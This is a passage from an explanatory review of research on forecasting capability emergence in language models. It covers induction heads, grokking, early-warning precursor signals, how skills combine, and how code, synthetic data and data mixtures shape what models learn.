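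Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, networks that process text in layers containing attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions in the text. Induction heads are attention heads that complete repeated sequences. For example, the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "the Dursleys" several times, and the tokenizer splits this unusual name into pieces. When the first pieces reappear, a model with induction heads predicts that the rest of the name will follow, as it did before.

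This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it. In the later layer, the induction head attends to a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token at that position. The procedure works for any tokens, including random ones, so it is a small algorithm rather than a store of memorised phrases.

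Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model gains from more preceding text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Early in training, the gain was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. A gain of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. The final gain was about the same in models of very different sizes.

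This change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning an ability such as arithmetic does not. It also made some predictions worse. After two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", the models assigned a higher probability than before to "Dursley" following the next "Mrs", so they predicted the first "Mrs Potter" less accurately.

Three further findings suggest that induction heads caused the gain. Single-layer models, which cannot link two heads in this way, never showed the gain. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one head could also use the preceding token, single-layer models did show it, and deeper models showed it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the gain disappeared. They did not run this removal experiment on their largest models, and for some of those they had only 15 snapshots from the whole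 training run. Something else may have formed at the same time, such as a general ability to link layers. The gain is also broader than GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from solved examples, which Yin and Steinhardt later attributed mainly to other heads.

Induction heads form quickly, and all sufficiently deep models seem to learn them, both of which fit Michaud and colleagues' theory. But induction heads also depend on previous-token heads, and ranking patterns by frequency doesn't account for that dependence.

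### Predicting the time from the training plan

Studies had put the arrival of induction heads anywhere from 64 million to several billion tokens into training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings explain most of the variation. Batch size is the number of passages that a network processes before each update of its parameters, and context size is the length of a passage in tokens. Their fitted formula is

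tokens until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × (batch size)^0.63 × (context size)^0.38

The predicted time is about 46 million tokens with batches of 16 passages of 1,024 tokens each, and about 170 million with batches of 128, although the larger batches require fewer than half as many updates. Across models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986. Model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the configurations with other seeds changed the times only slightly.

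This result is remarkable because a developer can use the formula before training starts to forecast when a new pattern will form. But the settings range over several orders of magnitude, so the correlation could be high even if individual predictions were off by a large factor. Aoyama and colleagues also trained no models larger than 350 million parameters, and used the public Pythia models for larger sizes. And they could fit the formula only because they already knew which pattern to look for and had many runs in which it had formed.

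They also studied whether induction heads form at all, using artificial text with adjustable amounts of repetition. They varied two properties. Frequency is how often a token appears that has already occurred earlier in the passage. Reliability is how often the same token then follows as the last time. Induction heads formed only above a boundary that they describe by

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

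The same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are such recurrences, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

The two properties affect learning differently. Suppose that in one text 10% of tokens are recurrences and half of these have the same continuation as before, while in another 50% are recurrences and a tenth of these do. Completed repetitions then occur at 5% of positions in both texts. Induction heads formed in the first kind of text but never in the second, where copying the earlier continuation would usually have been a mistake. A rule that counts only how often a pattern would help, as in the forecast for Gopher and Chinchilla, would have treated the two texts as equal.

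The effect of context size also depends on the task. In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, induction heads formed after fewer updates when passages were longer. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal task with a simplified transformer and found that the time induction heads took to form grew with the square of the context length. To explain a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer passages of real text contain more repetitions to learn from but also make it harder to find the right earlier token, and that an artificial task can isolate the second effect. A timing formula from one setting can therefore be wrong in another about whether longer contexts speed up or slow down learning, even for the same pattern.

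### Progress that scores do not show

A capability that appears abruptly would be easier to foresee if the network had been making gradual progress towards it. In the sparse parity problem, networks do no better than guessing for most of training, then learn to solve the task within a short time. Barak and colleagues considered whether the training algorithm searches at random until it happens to find a solution. If it did, some runs should succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials, none did. The time to success also depended mostly on the random starting parameters. Runs that started from the same parameters but used different training examples succeeded at similar times.

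They attribute this to the updates, which on average strengthen the connections to the relevant positions slightly more than the others. This advantage accumulates, but the loss and the error rate hardly change until it is large. For an idealised network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at 49% or more for almost the whole time before success, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who tracked the right internal quantity could have seen progress throughout training.

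Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give a detailed example of such a quantity in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. Their task was addition with wrap-around, as on a clock, where seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Their main experiment used a clock with 113 positions. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

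Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds by examining it after training. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the two angles using the trigonometric formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, and picks the answer that best matches the combined angle. It does this at five frequencies, or speeds of rotation, at once, so that the five results agree only on the right answer. Accuracy fell to chance when they disabled those five frequencies, but the network performed slightly better when they disabled the other 95% of frequencies.

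Knowing this, they could check how much of the method was already present in earlier snapshots. They measured the network's loss when it could use only the five frequencies, and its loss when it could use everything else. Both measures improved steadily before the accuracy jumped. They conclude that the network first memorises, then gradually builds the general method alongside its memorised answers, and finally removes those answers. Accuracy jumps during this last stage, when the general method is already in place. This stage depends on weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters and so removes whatever the network no longer needs.

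This is flawed as an advance warning because Nanda and colleagues could define their measures in *Progress measures for grokking* only after they had taken apart a network that had already made the jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots of the network. The measures help with the next network that learns the same thing, but not with a capability that no network has yet shown.

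### An early warning, scored as a forecast

Hidden progress makes a warning possible in principle, but a useful warning must come early, and there should be no false alarms when no new capability is coming. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested for both. It is a single-author preprint with experiments run on one consumer graphics card, so independent confirmation matters more than usual. Howe did publish the predictions and scoring rules before collecting the data, and reports that several predictions failed.

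Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Howe counted induction as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2 nats, which means about seven times as much probability on the right token. Aoyama and colleagues' formula gives the same time for induction to appear in all 30 models, so it cannot explain why some learn it sooner than others. The warning sign for induction was the formation of the previous-token head it needs.

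The order in which the precursor appeared almost perfectly matched the order in which induction appeared (rank correlation 0.977). The precursor's median warning came 975 training steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the run up to that point. A rule based on the training loss predicted the order just as well, so the correlation alone doesn't distinguish the two signals, but the rule's median warning came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was practically under way.

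In these runs, induction always appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so always guessing the midpoint would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. Howe's forecasts gave a much narrower interval, 300 steps wide, which contained the true time in all 15 runs not used to set it. The rule, fixed in advance, was also right on all 10 runs of a wider network and on 9 out of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

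The rule failed when Howe changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. Halving it more than doubled the gap between precursor and induction. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the precursor came at a nearly constant fraction of the time to induction, with a median of 0.843, and proposed a new rule that induction will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the precursor does. This rule was right on all five runs of a further test at another learning rate, but it is much less precise. If the precursor appears at step 5,500, the predicted interval runs from about step 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 runs. Nobody knows why the fraction is about 0.84, or whether it would be the same for another capability.

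To test for false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. There were no false alarms at first, but in that artificial language a previous-token head was useful only for induction. Howe then built a language in which the preceding token directly helps to predict the next one, and again blocked induction. The previous-token head still formed, and the warning was false in all 10 runs.

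A combined signal, which required the previous-token head and some early copying behaviour to be present at the same moment, gave no false alarms in either language. In the misleading language, it also ranked all ten successful runs in the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Neither sign was reliable on its own in that language, since early copying also gave a premature alarm in two of the ten successful runs. Howe could design both the misleading language and the combined signal because researchers had already worked out how induction heads function.

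In a separate set of experiments on grokking, Howe tried a signal that doesn't require such knowledge, based on general statistics of the network's internal activity. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning before the jump. But on fresh runs it raised false alarms, and it responded largely to changes Howe had made to the training, not to the approaching jump. A signal can work without a theory of a capability only if it can distinguish that capability from everything else the network might be learning, which this one couldn't do. Howe's was only one attempt, and other general signals may work better.

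The previous-token head also forms before induction in larger models that Howe didn't train. After a billion training tokens, OLMo-2, an openly available language model, had the head but could not yet copy repeated text. It could by the next snapshot Howe used, at 21 billion tokens. Such public models can't be used to test whether the warning accurately predicts timing in individual runs, because all five Pythia models that Howe examined learned induction between the same two snapshots, and there is only one run of each.

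A company training its largest model has a single run, so unlike Howe, it cannot measure how the gap varies between seeds, and it has no comparison runs in which it has blocked the capability. Howe thinks developers could in principle create such runs at any scale, but they would first have to decide which capability to block and know what in the data or the network it depends on. For most dangerous capabilities, no one has identified a precursor. The warning would also come late. If a capability appeared after a trillion tokens and the same fraction held, its precursor would appear at about 840 billion, long after the company had committed to the run.

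Researchers knew what the previous-token head was for because they had already seen induction heads. Someone who found a previous-token head without knowing about induction would have no particular reason to expect the network to soon copy repeated text, because the head does something different on its own than it does together with a second head.

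## What do learned patterns make possible in combination?

Even if a forecaster had a complete and correct list of the skills the next model will learn, she would have to work out what the model could do by combining them, and there are far too many combinations to go through. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four. Adding one more skill creates another 100 pairs and 4,950 groups of three.

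Most of these combinations are uninteresting. A model that can convert miles to kilometres and name the capital of Peru can do both in one reply, but that reply is no more useful than two separate ones. Combinations matter when one skill supplies what another needs, as the previous-token head does for the induction head. Breaking into a computer system also requires chaining several skills together. The forecaster cannot tell from her list which combinations are like this, or whether the model will be able to use the skills together.

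### Waiting for the last part

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, give a simple account of when a combined ability appears. Suppose that at each training step a network has a probability p of learning any particular skill it still lacks. The chance that it still lacks the skill after t steps is (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has learned it is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If a task needs n skills, and the network learns them independently and never forgets one, the chance that it has all of them is

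(1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 5, this gives:

| Training step | Chance of having one particular skill | Chance of having all five |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |

The arithmetic is the same as for an exact-match score on a long answer, with skills in place of tokens. The percentages describe many training runs, but in any single run the ability appears at the step when the network learns the last of the five skills.

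Tasks that combine more skills become possible later, but the delay grows slowly. The chance that a network has every skill a task needs reaches one half at about step 69 for one skill, step 204 for five and step 495 for a hundred. A network that has learned most of its skills would therefore gain a great many combinations quickly, which Okawa and colleagues call an explosion of capabilities.

Researchers looked for this effect in diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise from it in stages. Each training picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small, but only four of the eight possible combinations appeared. The network first learned to draw those four, then the ones that differed from a training example in one property. The small blue triangle differed from even the closest training examples in two, and the network learned to draw it only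 around the 40th pass through the data. Three classifiers judged shape, colour and size. The product of their scores rose suddenly, while the sum rose smoothly.

The jump happened mostly because the network learned colour late. It drew roughly the right shapes and sizes by the fourth pass, but it kept drawing things in red, the more common colour, for much longer. The formula gives every skill the same chance of being learned, but here one slow skill delayed the whole task. If one of the five skills in the table had a p of 0.001, the chance of having all five at step 300 would be 21% instead of 78%. A forecaster therefore needs to know most about the skill the network will learn last.

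The order was mostly the same in a further test on photographs of faces, where the three properties were gender, smiling and hair colour, but one combination missing from the training data improved before the combinations that were included. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the unequal numbers of men and women in the photographs.

The independence assumption is doubtful. Minniti and colleagues argue that learning one pattern changes how hard the next one is to learn, as learning to square does for x^8. At the extreme, a network might always learn all five skills at the same moment. Its chance of having the full set at step 100 would then be 63%, six times the figure in the table, although each skill's learning curve would be the same. So even perfect measurements of each skill's curve would not be enough to calculate the curve for the combination.

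The formula also equates having all the parts with being able to combine them, which is a bigger problem.

### A theory of how many skills a model can combine

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) tried to derive the growth of combined skills from the scaling law. They treat language as a huge collection of short passages. Understanding each passage takes several skills drawn at random from a long list, and multiple-choice questions test whether the model has understood it.

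Arora and Goyal give the example of a sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". To tell who feared violence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun and know something about councils and demonstrations. A model that gives the two answers equal probability has a loss of 0.69 on the question, whereas a person has a loss of zero. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes on such questions closely follow the part of the loss above the floor. Under the Chinchilla formula, this part falls by about half when the model and its training text both become ten times larger.

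To illustrate the rest of the argument with round numbers, suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. If we join the passages in twos, about 20% of the double passages contain a mistake. If a single passage uses k skills, a double passage uses 2k, which we can treat as k pairs. A model with ten times the parameters and text makes mistakes on only 5% of single passages, and therefore on about 10% of double passages. This matches the smaller model's error rate on single passages, so anything Arora and Goyal can prove about the smaller model's competence on single skills also applies to the larger model's competence on pairs. Another tenfold increase in parameters and text extends the result to groups of four.

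Ten times the parameters and ten times the text take about 100 times the compute. Going from single skills to groups of four takes two such increases, or about 10,000 times the compute. The group size grows slowly, but the number of possible groups becomes enormous. In one illustration, a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at 10,000 single skills. A larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most groups of eight. There are more than 10^27 such groups, so the training text could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

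The weakest assumption here seems to be that skills mix randomly. Writers choose skills that belong together, and very few passages need both organic chemistry and humor. If a combination hardly ever occurs in text, a model can fail at it with almost no effect on the loss, so a falling loss is no evidence that the model has learned it. Arora and Goyal allow for separate bodies of text, such as mathematics and news, but then a forecaster needs to know how fast the loss falls within each one, which the overall scaling law doesn't provide.

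The theory also covers only groups no larger than the number of skills that a single passage uses, and it concerns answering questions about text like the training text, which is different from carrying out a task. The most important limit is that its guarantee applies to most groups of a given size. The guarantee is a lower bound, so a real model may do better, but the theory doesn't identify the groups on which a model will fail. A forecaster worried about one dangerous combination would therefore learn very little from it.

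### Testing combinations at random

Arora and Goyal then worked with Yu, Kaur and colleagues on *Skill-Mix* (2023), which measured how many skills existing chatbots could combine. They listed 101 language skills and 100 fairly rare topics. For each test, they picked a few skills and one topic at random, and the chatbot had to write a short text about the topic that used all the skills. In one case, it had to write at most two sentences about sewing that contained a metaphor, a red herring and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; so Q"). Other language models graded the answers, and people checked a sample.

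Most chatbots struggled to combine three skills in one answer, but GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues themselves needed more than seven minutes on average to write an answer with four. They estimate that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a mix of skills and topic that did not occur in its training text. OpenAI has kept that text secret, so the estimate relies on a guess about its size, but it still supports the claim that a model can use combinations that were not in its training text.

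The results also show that separate tests are a poor guide to how well a model combines skills. Several models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard scored below it on *Skill-Mix*. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained these models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests, which weakened their more general abilities.

This is a weak test of the theory because the chatbots came from different companies and differed in much more than scale. The comparison therefore cannot confirm that a tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills. Before the test, Yu and colleagues had also removed skills that were hard to combine with others. That makes sense for an exam that has to be gradable, but the scores probably overstate how well the models combine skills in general. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so five skills should not be taken as a limit for later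 models.

### Combining is partly a skill of its own

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers asked whether a small model could learn to combine skills after its main training. They had GPT-4 write texts that used one, two or three skills, and kept about 14,000 that earned full marks. The combinations used only literary and rhetorical skills. Skills from other categories, such as logic and theory of mind, appeared in the training texts one at a time but never together. The researchers then fine-tuned two small chatbots on these texts and tested them on combinations of the second group. The share of answers with full marks changed as follows:

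| Held-out skills to combine | Mistral-7B, before and after | LLaMA-2-13B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 8%, 49% | 4%, 37% |
| Four | 1%, 26% | 1%, 9% |
| Five | 1%, 13% | 0%, 2% |

No training text had combined more than three skills, yet both models improved at combining four, and Mistral also clearly improved at five. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general ability to combine skills, which they call a meta-skill. This goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can combine no more skills than appear together in a single training passage.

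A control experiment is more telling for forecasters, because LLaMA became much better at individual skills but no better at combining them. When the researchers fine-tuned it only on texts that used a single skill, its score on single literary and rhetorical skills rose from 52% to 87%. If combining two skills required only being able to use each one, its score on pairs should have risen from about 27% (0.52 × 0.52) to about 76%. Instead, it fell from 17% to 15%, and the score on groups of three fell from 2% to zero. The comparison is rough, because each score counts the best of three attempts and an answer that used two skills had to fit them into one sentence, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

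Mistral, by contrast, improved from 18% to 43% on pairs after the same single-skill training. The researchers suggest that it was already better at combining skills and had lacked only practice with the individual ones. Two models can therefore respond quite differently to the same improvement in individual skills, and a forecaster would have to test for this in advance.

Training texts that combined more skills were also more effective. When tested on all 101 skills, LLaMA got full marks for 17% of its three-skill answers after training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills. After training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of which used three skills, it got full marks for 30%. This fits Arora and Goyal's prediction that text using more skills at once should be better for learning them.

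GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the answers, so it might have favoured models that imitated it. The researchers repeated part of the grading with Claude 3 Opus, which gave higher grades overall, but the improvement was similar. They could not afford to repeat the training with other seeds. The skills are all fairly closely related uses of language, so the result may not carry over to combinations of, say, chemistry and programming.

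Still, about 14,000 examples is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens in a model's main training. If a developer can improve thousands of combinations at once with so little, a forecast based on how well a model combines skills before post-training may soon be too low. Reinforcement learning might have the same effect.

### When the parts do not combine

Okawa and colleagues deliberately caused a failure by training a network on four combinations that included every shape, colour and size but made one property hard to separate from the triangle. The network drew small triangles when asked for small circles. They then fine-tuned it on one missing combination at a time. In some cases this did not correct the original mistake, and in others the network stopped correctly drawing things it had drawn correctly before.

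Larger image models fail in similar ways. The widely used model Stable Diffusion could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in an unusual colour, it tended to change the background or the lighting instead. Okawa and colleagues think this is because its training images didn't include pandas in different colours. A forecast based on an accurate list of its skills, including drawing pandas and changing an animal's colour, would have wrongly predicted that it could combine the two.

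Minniti and colleagues found a more recent example in 2026, when they trained small transformers to write out numbers in English. One got 84.9% of a balanced set of numbers right, but only 61.7% of those with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The network already used every word in "three thousand two" elsewhere, but it also had to skip the empty places, and its 300 training examples gave it little practice at that. Minniti and colleagues then trained the same kind of network with extra targets derived from a short program that names numbers correctly, and accuracy on numbers with zeros in the middle rose to 89%. So the original network was large enough to learn the combination, and its failure came from the training.

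None of these experiments involved the largest language models, and some of the failures may disappear with scale or better data. But the experiments show that a network can learn every visible part of a task and still fail at the whole task, for reasons that testing the parts would not reveal.

### Do the parts come first?

If a network nearly always learned the parts of a task before the whole, a forecaster could at least treat an unlearned part as evidence that the network would not learn the whole task soon. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, examined whether this happens in openly available language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using saved copies from the first trillion tokens of training. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as capitalizing a word or translating it, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One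 composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING".

Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold. By that measure, models trained on different data learned the tasks in much the same order. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81. Copying came early, followed by changes of case, grammatical changes such as plurals, and translation. The agreement depends on how learning is defined, since it became much weaker when they set the threshold relative to each model's own best score.

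In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word. The rule is useful, but it holds only about 70% of the time, even counting ties in its favour. The exceptions resemble the behaviour of the parity networks that learned a child task before its parent when the child was more common, although nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

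Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the whole learning curve of a composite task without using its scores. For each task, they recorded the network's average internal activity just before it gave a correct answer. Tasks with similar activity tended to have similar learning curves, so they predicted a composite task's curve from the curves of the tasks most similar to it. On average over nine models, the predicted accuracy was off by about 11 percentage points. When they used only simple tasks, the error rose to about 24 points. In most models the predicted curve still had roughly the right shape, so the error was mainly in the level of accuracy. Composite tasks evidently have something in common that their parts lack, which fits the finding that combining is partly a separate skill.

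The method cannot yet forecast a new capability, because it needs examples that the model has already answered correctly. It can only reconstruct how the model learned a task. Liu and colleagues also left out tasks whose scores barely changed. Most of these involved spelling a word backwards, and the models usually scored zero on them throughout training. The reversal itself may be the cause, since GPT-3 was almost unable to read reversed words. But these are the tasks where a forecaster would most want to know whether the model would ever succeed.

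### Using a measured list of skills

Suppose a forecaster finds that the latest model performs each of five skills correctly 90% of the time, and she believes a task needs all five. If errors are independent, the model will succeed at the task 59% of the time. If errors tend to occur together, the rate could be as high as 90%, and if the model cannot combine the skills, it will be zero. She can narrow this range by testing some pairs of skills and comparing the scores with the 81% expected if errors are independent. If someone had done this with LLaMA and Mistral, the difference between them would have been obvious before anyone tested groups of four or five.

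She should also look for the weakest skill. If four of the skills work 90% of the time and the fifth works 5% of the time, the fifth will probably determine when the capability arrives, so she should watch its trend most closely. But the model might learn to manage without the fifth skill, as some of the networks in these experiments apparently did.

Random testing works well for measuring a model's overall ability to combine skills. Yu and colleagues found that a few hundred trials were enough for a reliable average. But random testing is a poor way to find the few combinations that matter. If an evaluator tests a random 300 of the 161,700 groups of three that 100 skills can form and finds nothing dangerous, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the groups are dangerous, but that could still be about 1,600 groups.

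For those, she has to start instead with a task that would matter if a model could do it, and work out which skills it requires. She can then test the skills separately and in increasingly large groups, and repeat the tests after a little fine-tuning on examples that combine them. This works only if she has broken the task down correctly, and even a careful person might have left "skip the empty places" off the list for the number 3002.

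## What changes when the training data are of a new kind?

Developers often train the next model on new kinds of data, not just more of the same text. They add computer code or synthetic data generated by other models, fine-tune on a few thousand examples of one narrow task, or build new tasks for reinforcement learning. Scaling laws give forecasters little help with such changes, because every constant in a scaling law comes from runs on one mixture of data. Code, for example, is more regular than web pages, so a model trained on more code may reach a lower loss without being any better at history or law.

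New data also change which patterns are worth learning. Suppose that matching a bracket to a distant partner helps predict one token in a million on web pages and one in a thousand in code. If a developer replaces 10% of the web text with code, the pattern becomes useful about a hundred times as often. By Michaud and colleagues' rule, the network would learn it after about a hundredth as many tokens. Every pattern that occurs only in the web text becomes 10% rarer. To do the same calculation for the skills she cares about, the forecaster would have to know how often each one helps to predict data that perhaps nobody has trained on yet.

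### Equal loss, different abilities

Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, but all their models learned from the same text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested what happens when the text changes. They used more than 6,000 snapshots of models, some of which they trained themselves and some of which were public. For each snapshot they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to multiple-choice tests. The points for one kind of training data fell along a curve of the form

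test loss = K × (text loss − text floor)^κ + test floor

where K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the size of the network, the length of its passages or the learning rate barely moved the curve. Even replacing a transformer (Llama) with Mamba, which is built on quite different principles, made little difference. A change of training data shifted the curve substantially.

A comparison of networks with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, shows the size of the effect. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a broader collection, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

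| Network | Training text | Loss on general text | Loss on correct answers, average of five tests | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models are equally good at predicting general text, but the one trained on educational pages has a much lower loss on the tests. Most of that gap comes from MMLU, and the C4 model is slightly better on PIQA. The educational pages may have lowered the MMLU loss mainly by teaching the models to expect a letter after a list of options, rather than by teaching them knowledge. If the answer is a single letter, as in the usual version of the exam, blind guessing among four letters gives a loss of 1.39, and all four models have a higher loss than that.

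These are small models, and a lower loss on the answers doesn't always mean more correct answers. But the result means that a forecaster can treat two models with equal loss as roughly equal in ability only while the data stay fixed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this equivalence in *Small-Scale Experiments* to compare network designs with little compute, and they warn that it fails when the data change. It can even be unclear which of two datasets is better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that the answer sometimes reverses when researchers measure the loss on different text.

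### Does code teach reasoning?

Developers were already adding code to the training data of general-purpose models before anyone had carefully measured how it affected other tasks. Code made up 4.5% of the training mixture for Meta's Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3. Some results were encouraging. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, reports that a model trained only on web pages failed every task in bAbI, simple puzzles about short stories, and that adding code helped.

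Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models for *To Code, or Not to Code?*, the first broad study of the question. In one experiment, they trained models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each and varied only the share of code. Models trained on 25% code scored 3.4% higher on natural-language reasoning tests than those trained on none, and 3.4% lower on world knowledge. (These are relative changes, not percentage points.) At 75% code, reasoning scores held up, but knowledge scores were 31% lower. A model trained only on code scored 18% lower on reasoning and 86% lower on knowledge.

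The order of training mattered too. Networks trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a text-only network. The broad pattern was the same at 2.8 billion parameters. Aryabumi and colleagues concluded that code is critical for abilities far beyond programming.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which pooled results from existing models, gives a similar figure for the best share of code, 15–25% for reasoning in ordinary language. But *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) reports that more code can harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or world knowledge.

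More recent work suggests that "code" was too broad a category. Aryabumi and colleagues had included formatting languages such as HTML and Markdown, and documents in these formats contain much ordinary writing. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated standalone programs, with comments removed, from documents that mix code with explanation. They then trained models with and without the standalone programs, keeping the mixed documents and the total number of tokens the same.

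The programs made the models much better at programming, as expected, but scores on mathematics tests were 14% lower on average. The drop was larger on harder problems. Scores hardly changed on GSM8K's school problems, but were 23% lower on the harder MATH set and 47% lower on olympiad problems.

When Zhao and colleagues removed the programs, they replaced them with more of everything else, including mathematics. If programs had made up a fifth of the mixture, every other kind of text would have grown by a quarter. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by using tokens for programs instead of other text, and it doesn't show that training on programs itself damages mathematical ability. The loss might be smaller if the model were trained on more tokens in total.

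They also looked for what does help with hard mathematics. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text, then used it to pick out mathematical documents laid out like code, with explicit steps and cases. When these replaced some of the other mathematical text, scores rose by 23% on MATH and 48% on the olympiad problems, fell by 6% on GSM8K, and hardly changed on programming. The selected documents were about five times as long as ordinary MATH examples, so some of the benefit may come from the length of the worked solutions rather than their structure.

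The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they varied different data and used different tests. But a forecaster who had read only the earlier study could reasonably have predicted that training on more programs would improve a model's mathematics, and under Zhao and colleagues' conditions that prediction would have been wrong.

### A little synthetic data

Aryabumi and colleagues also tested synthetic code. They trained one network only on code from the web, and another with 10% of that code replaced by Python problems that a program had generated and formally verified. The second network scored 9% higher on reasoning and 45% higher on programming. The synthetic data contained only 3.2 billion tokens, so the network must have seen each one about six times.

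Replacing some of the web code with material from programming forums and notebooks improved reasoning by 6% but made programming 9% worse. The programming tests required short Python functions, similar to those in the synthetic problems, so part of the 45% probably reflects practice at that kind of task. The gain in reasoning is harder to explain this way. It shrank to about 2% when the network went on to train mainly on ordinary text, as a general-purpose model would.

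A scaling law that counts tokens would predict the same result for all of these replacements, but the content of the tokens mattered. The synthetic set is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine it to see why it worked so well.

### Thresholds in a mixture

Small amounts of new data can also have no effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer. They mixed these into ordinary web text and tested how many of the facts a network could recall.

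A network with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the training mixture. Above 30%, it began to learn them steadily. A network with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, learned almost nothing when they made up 30% of the mixture but scored 80% when they made up 40%. The jump also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it.

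Longer training didn't help the smaller network. When biographies made up 20% of its training data, it still recalled almost nothing from them after training on each one about 3,000 times. This conflicts with Michaud and colleagues' rule, which implies that the network should eventually have learned the biographies at any share.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by competition for space. A network can store only so much, and training favours whatever lowers the average loss most. Suppose its loss on web text is a floor plus A × M^−α, where M is its capacity. One more unit of capacity spent on web text then saves an amount proportional to M^−(α+1). A unit spent on a fact saves an amount proportional to how often the fact occurs in the mixture. The network should therefore store the fact only if its frequency exceeds

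threshold frequency ∝ M^−(α+1)

Below the threshold, the network performs better if it uses all its capacity for web text, however long it trains. A larger network has already learned the most useful things about web text, so it benefits from storing rarer facts too.

To check the formula, they trained networks of several sizes on biographies that appeared with very different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, while the formula predicted 1.28. Making a network ten times larger would lower the threshold by a factor of about 14 with the measured exponent and 19 with the predicted one. They also tested three families of public models, using page views of Wikipedia articles as a rough stand-in for frequency. The threshold again fell with size along an approximate power law, though at different rates in different families.

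The theory implies that if the biographies are too rare to learn, removing some of them should help, because each remaining one occurs more often. Experiments confirmed this. The 410-million-parameter network scored near zero on the full set, but 24% with a quarter of the biographies and 40% with 56% of them. With 62.5%, the score fell back to almost zero. A forecaster who had seen the 56% result would hardly have expected a few more biographies to cause that drop.

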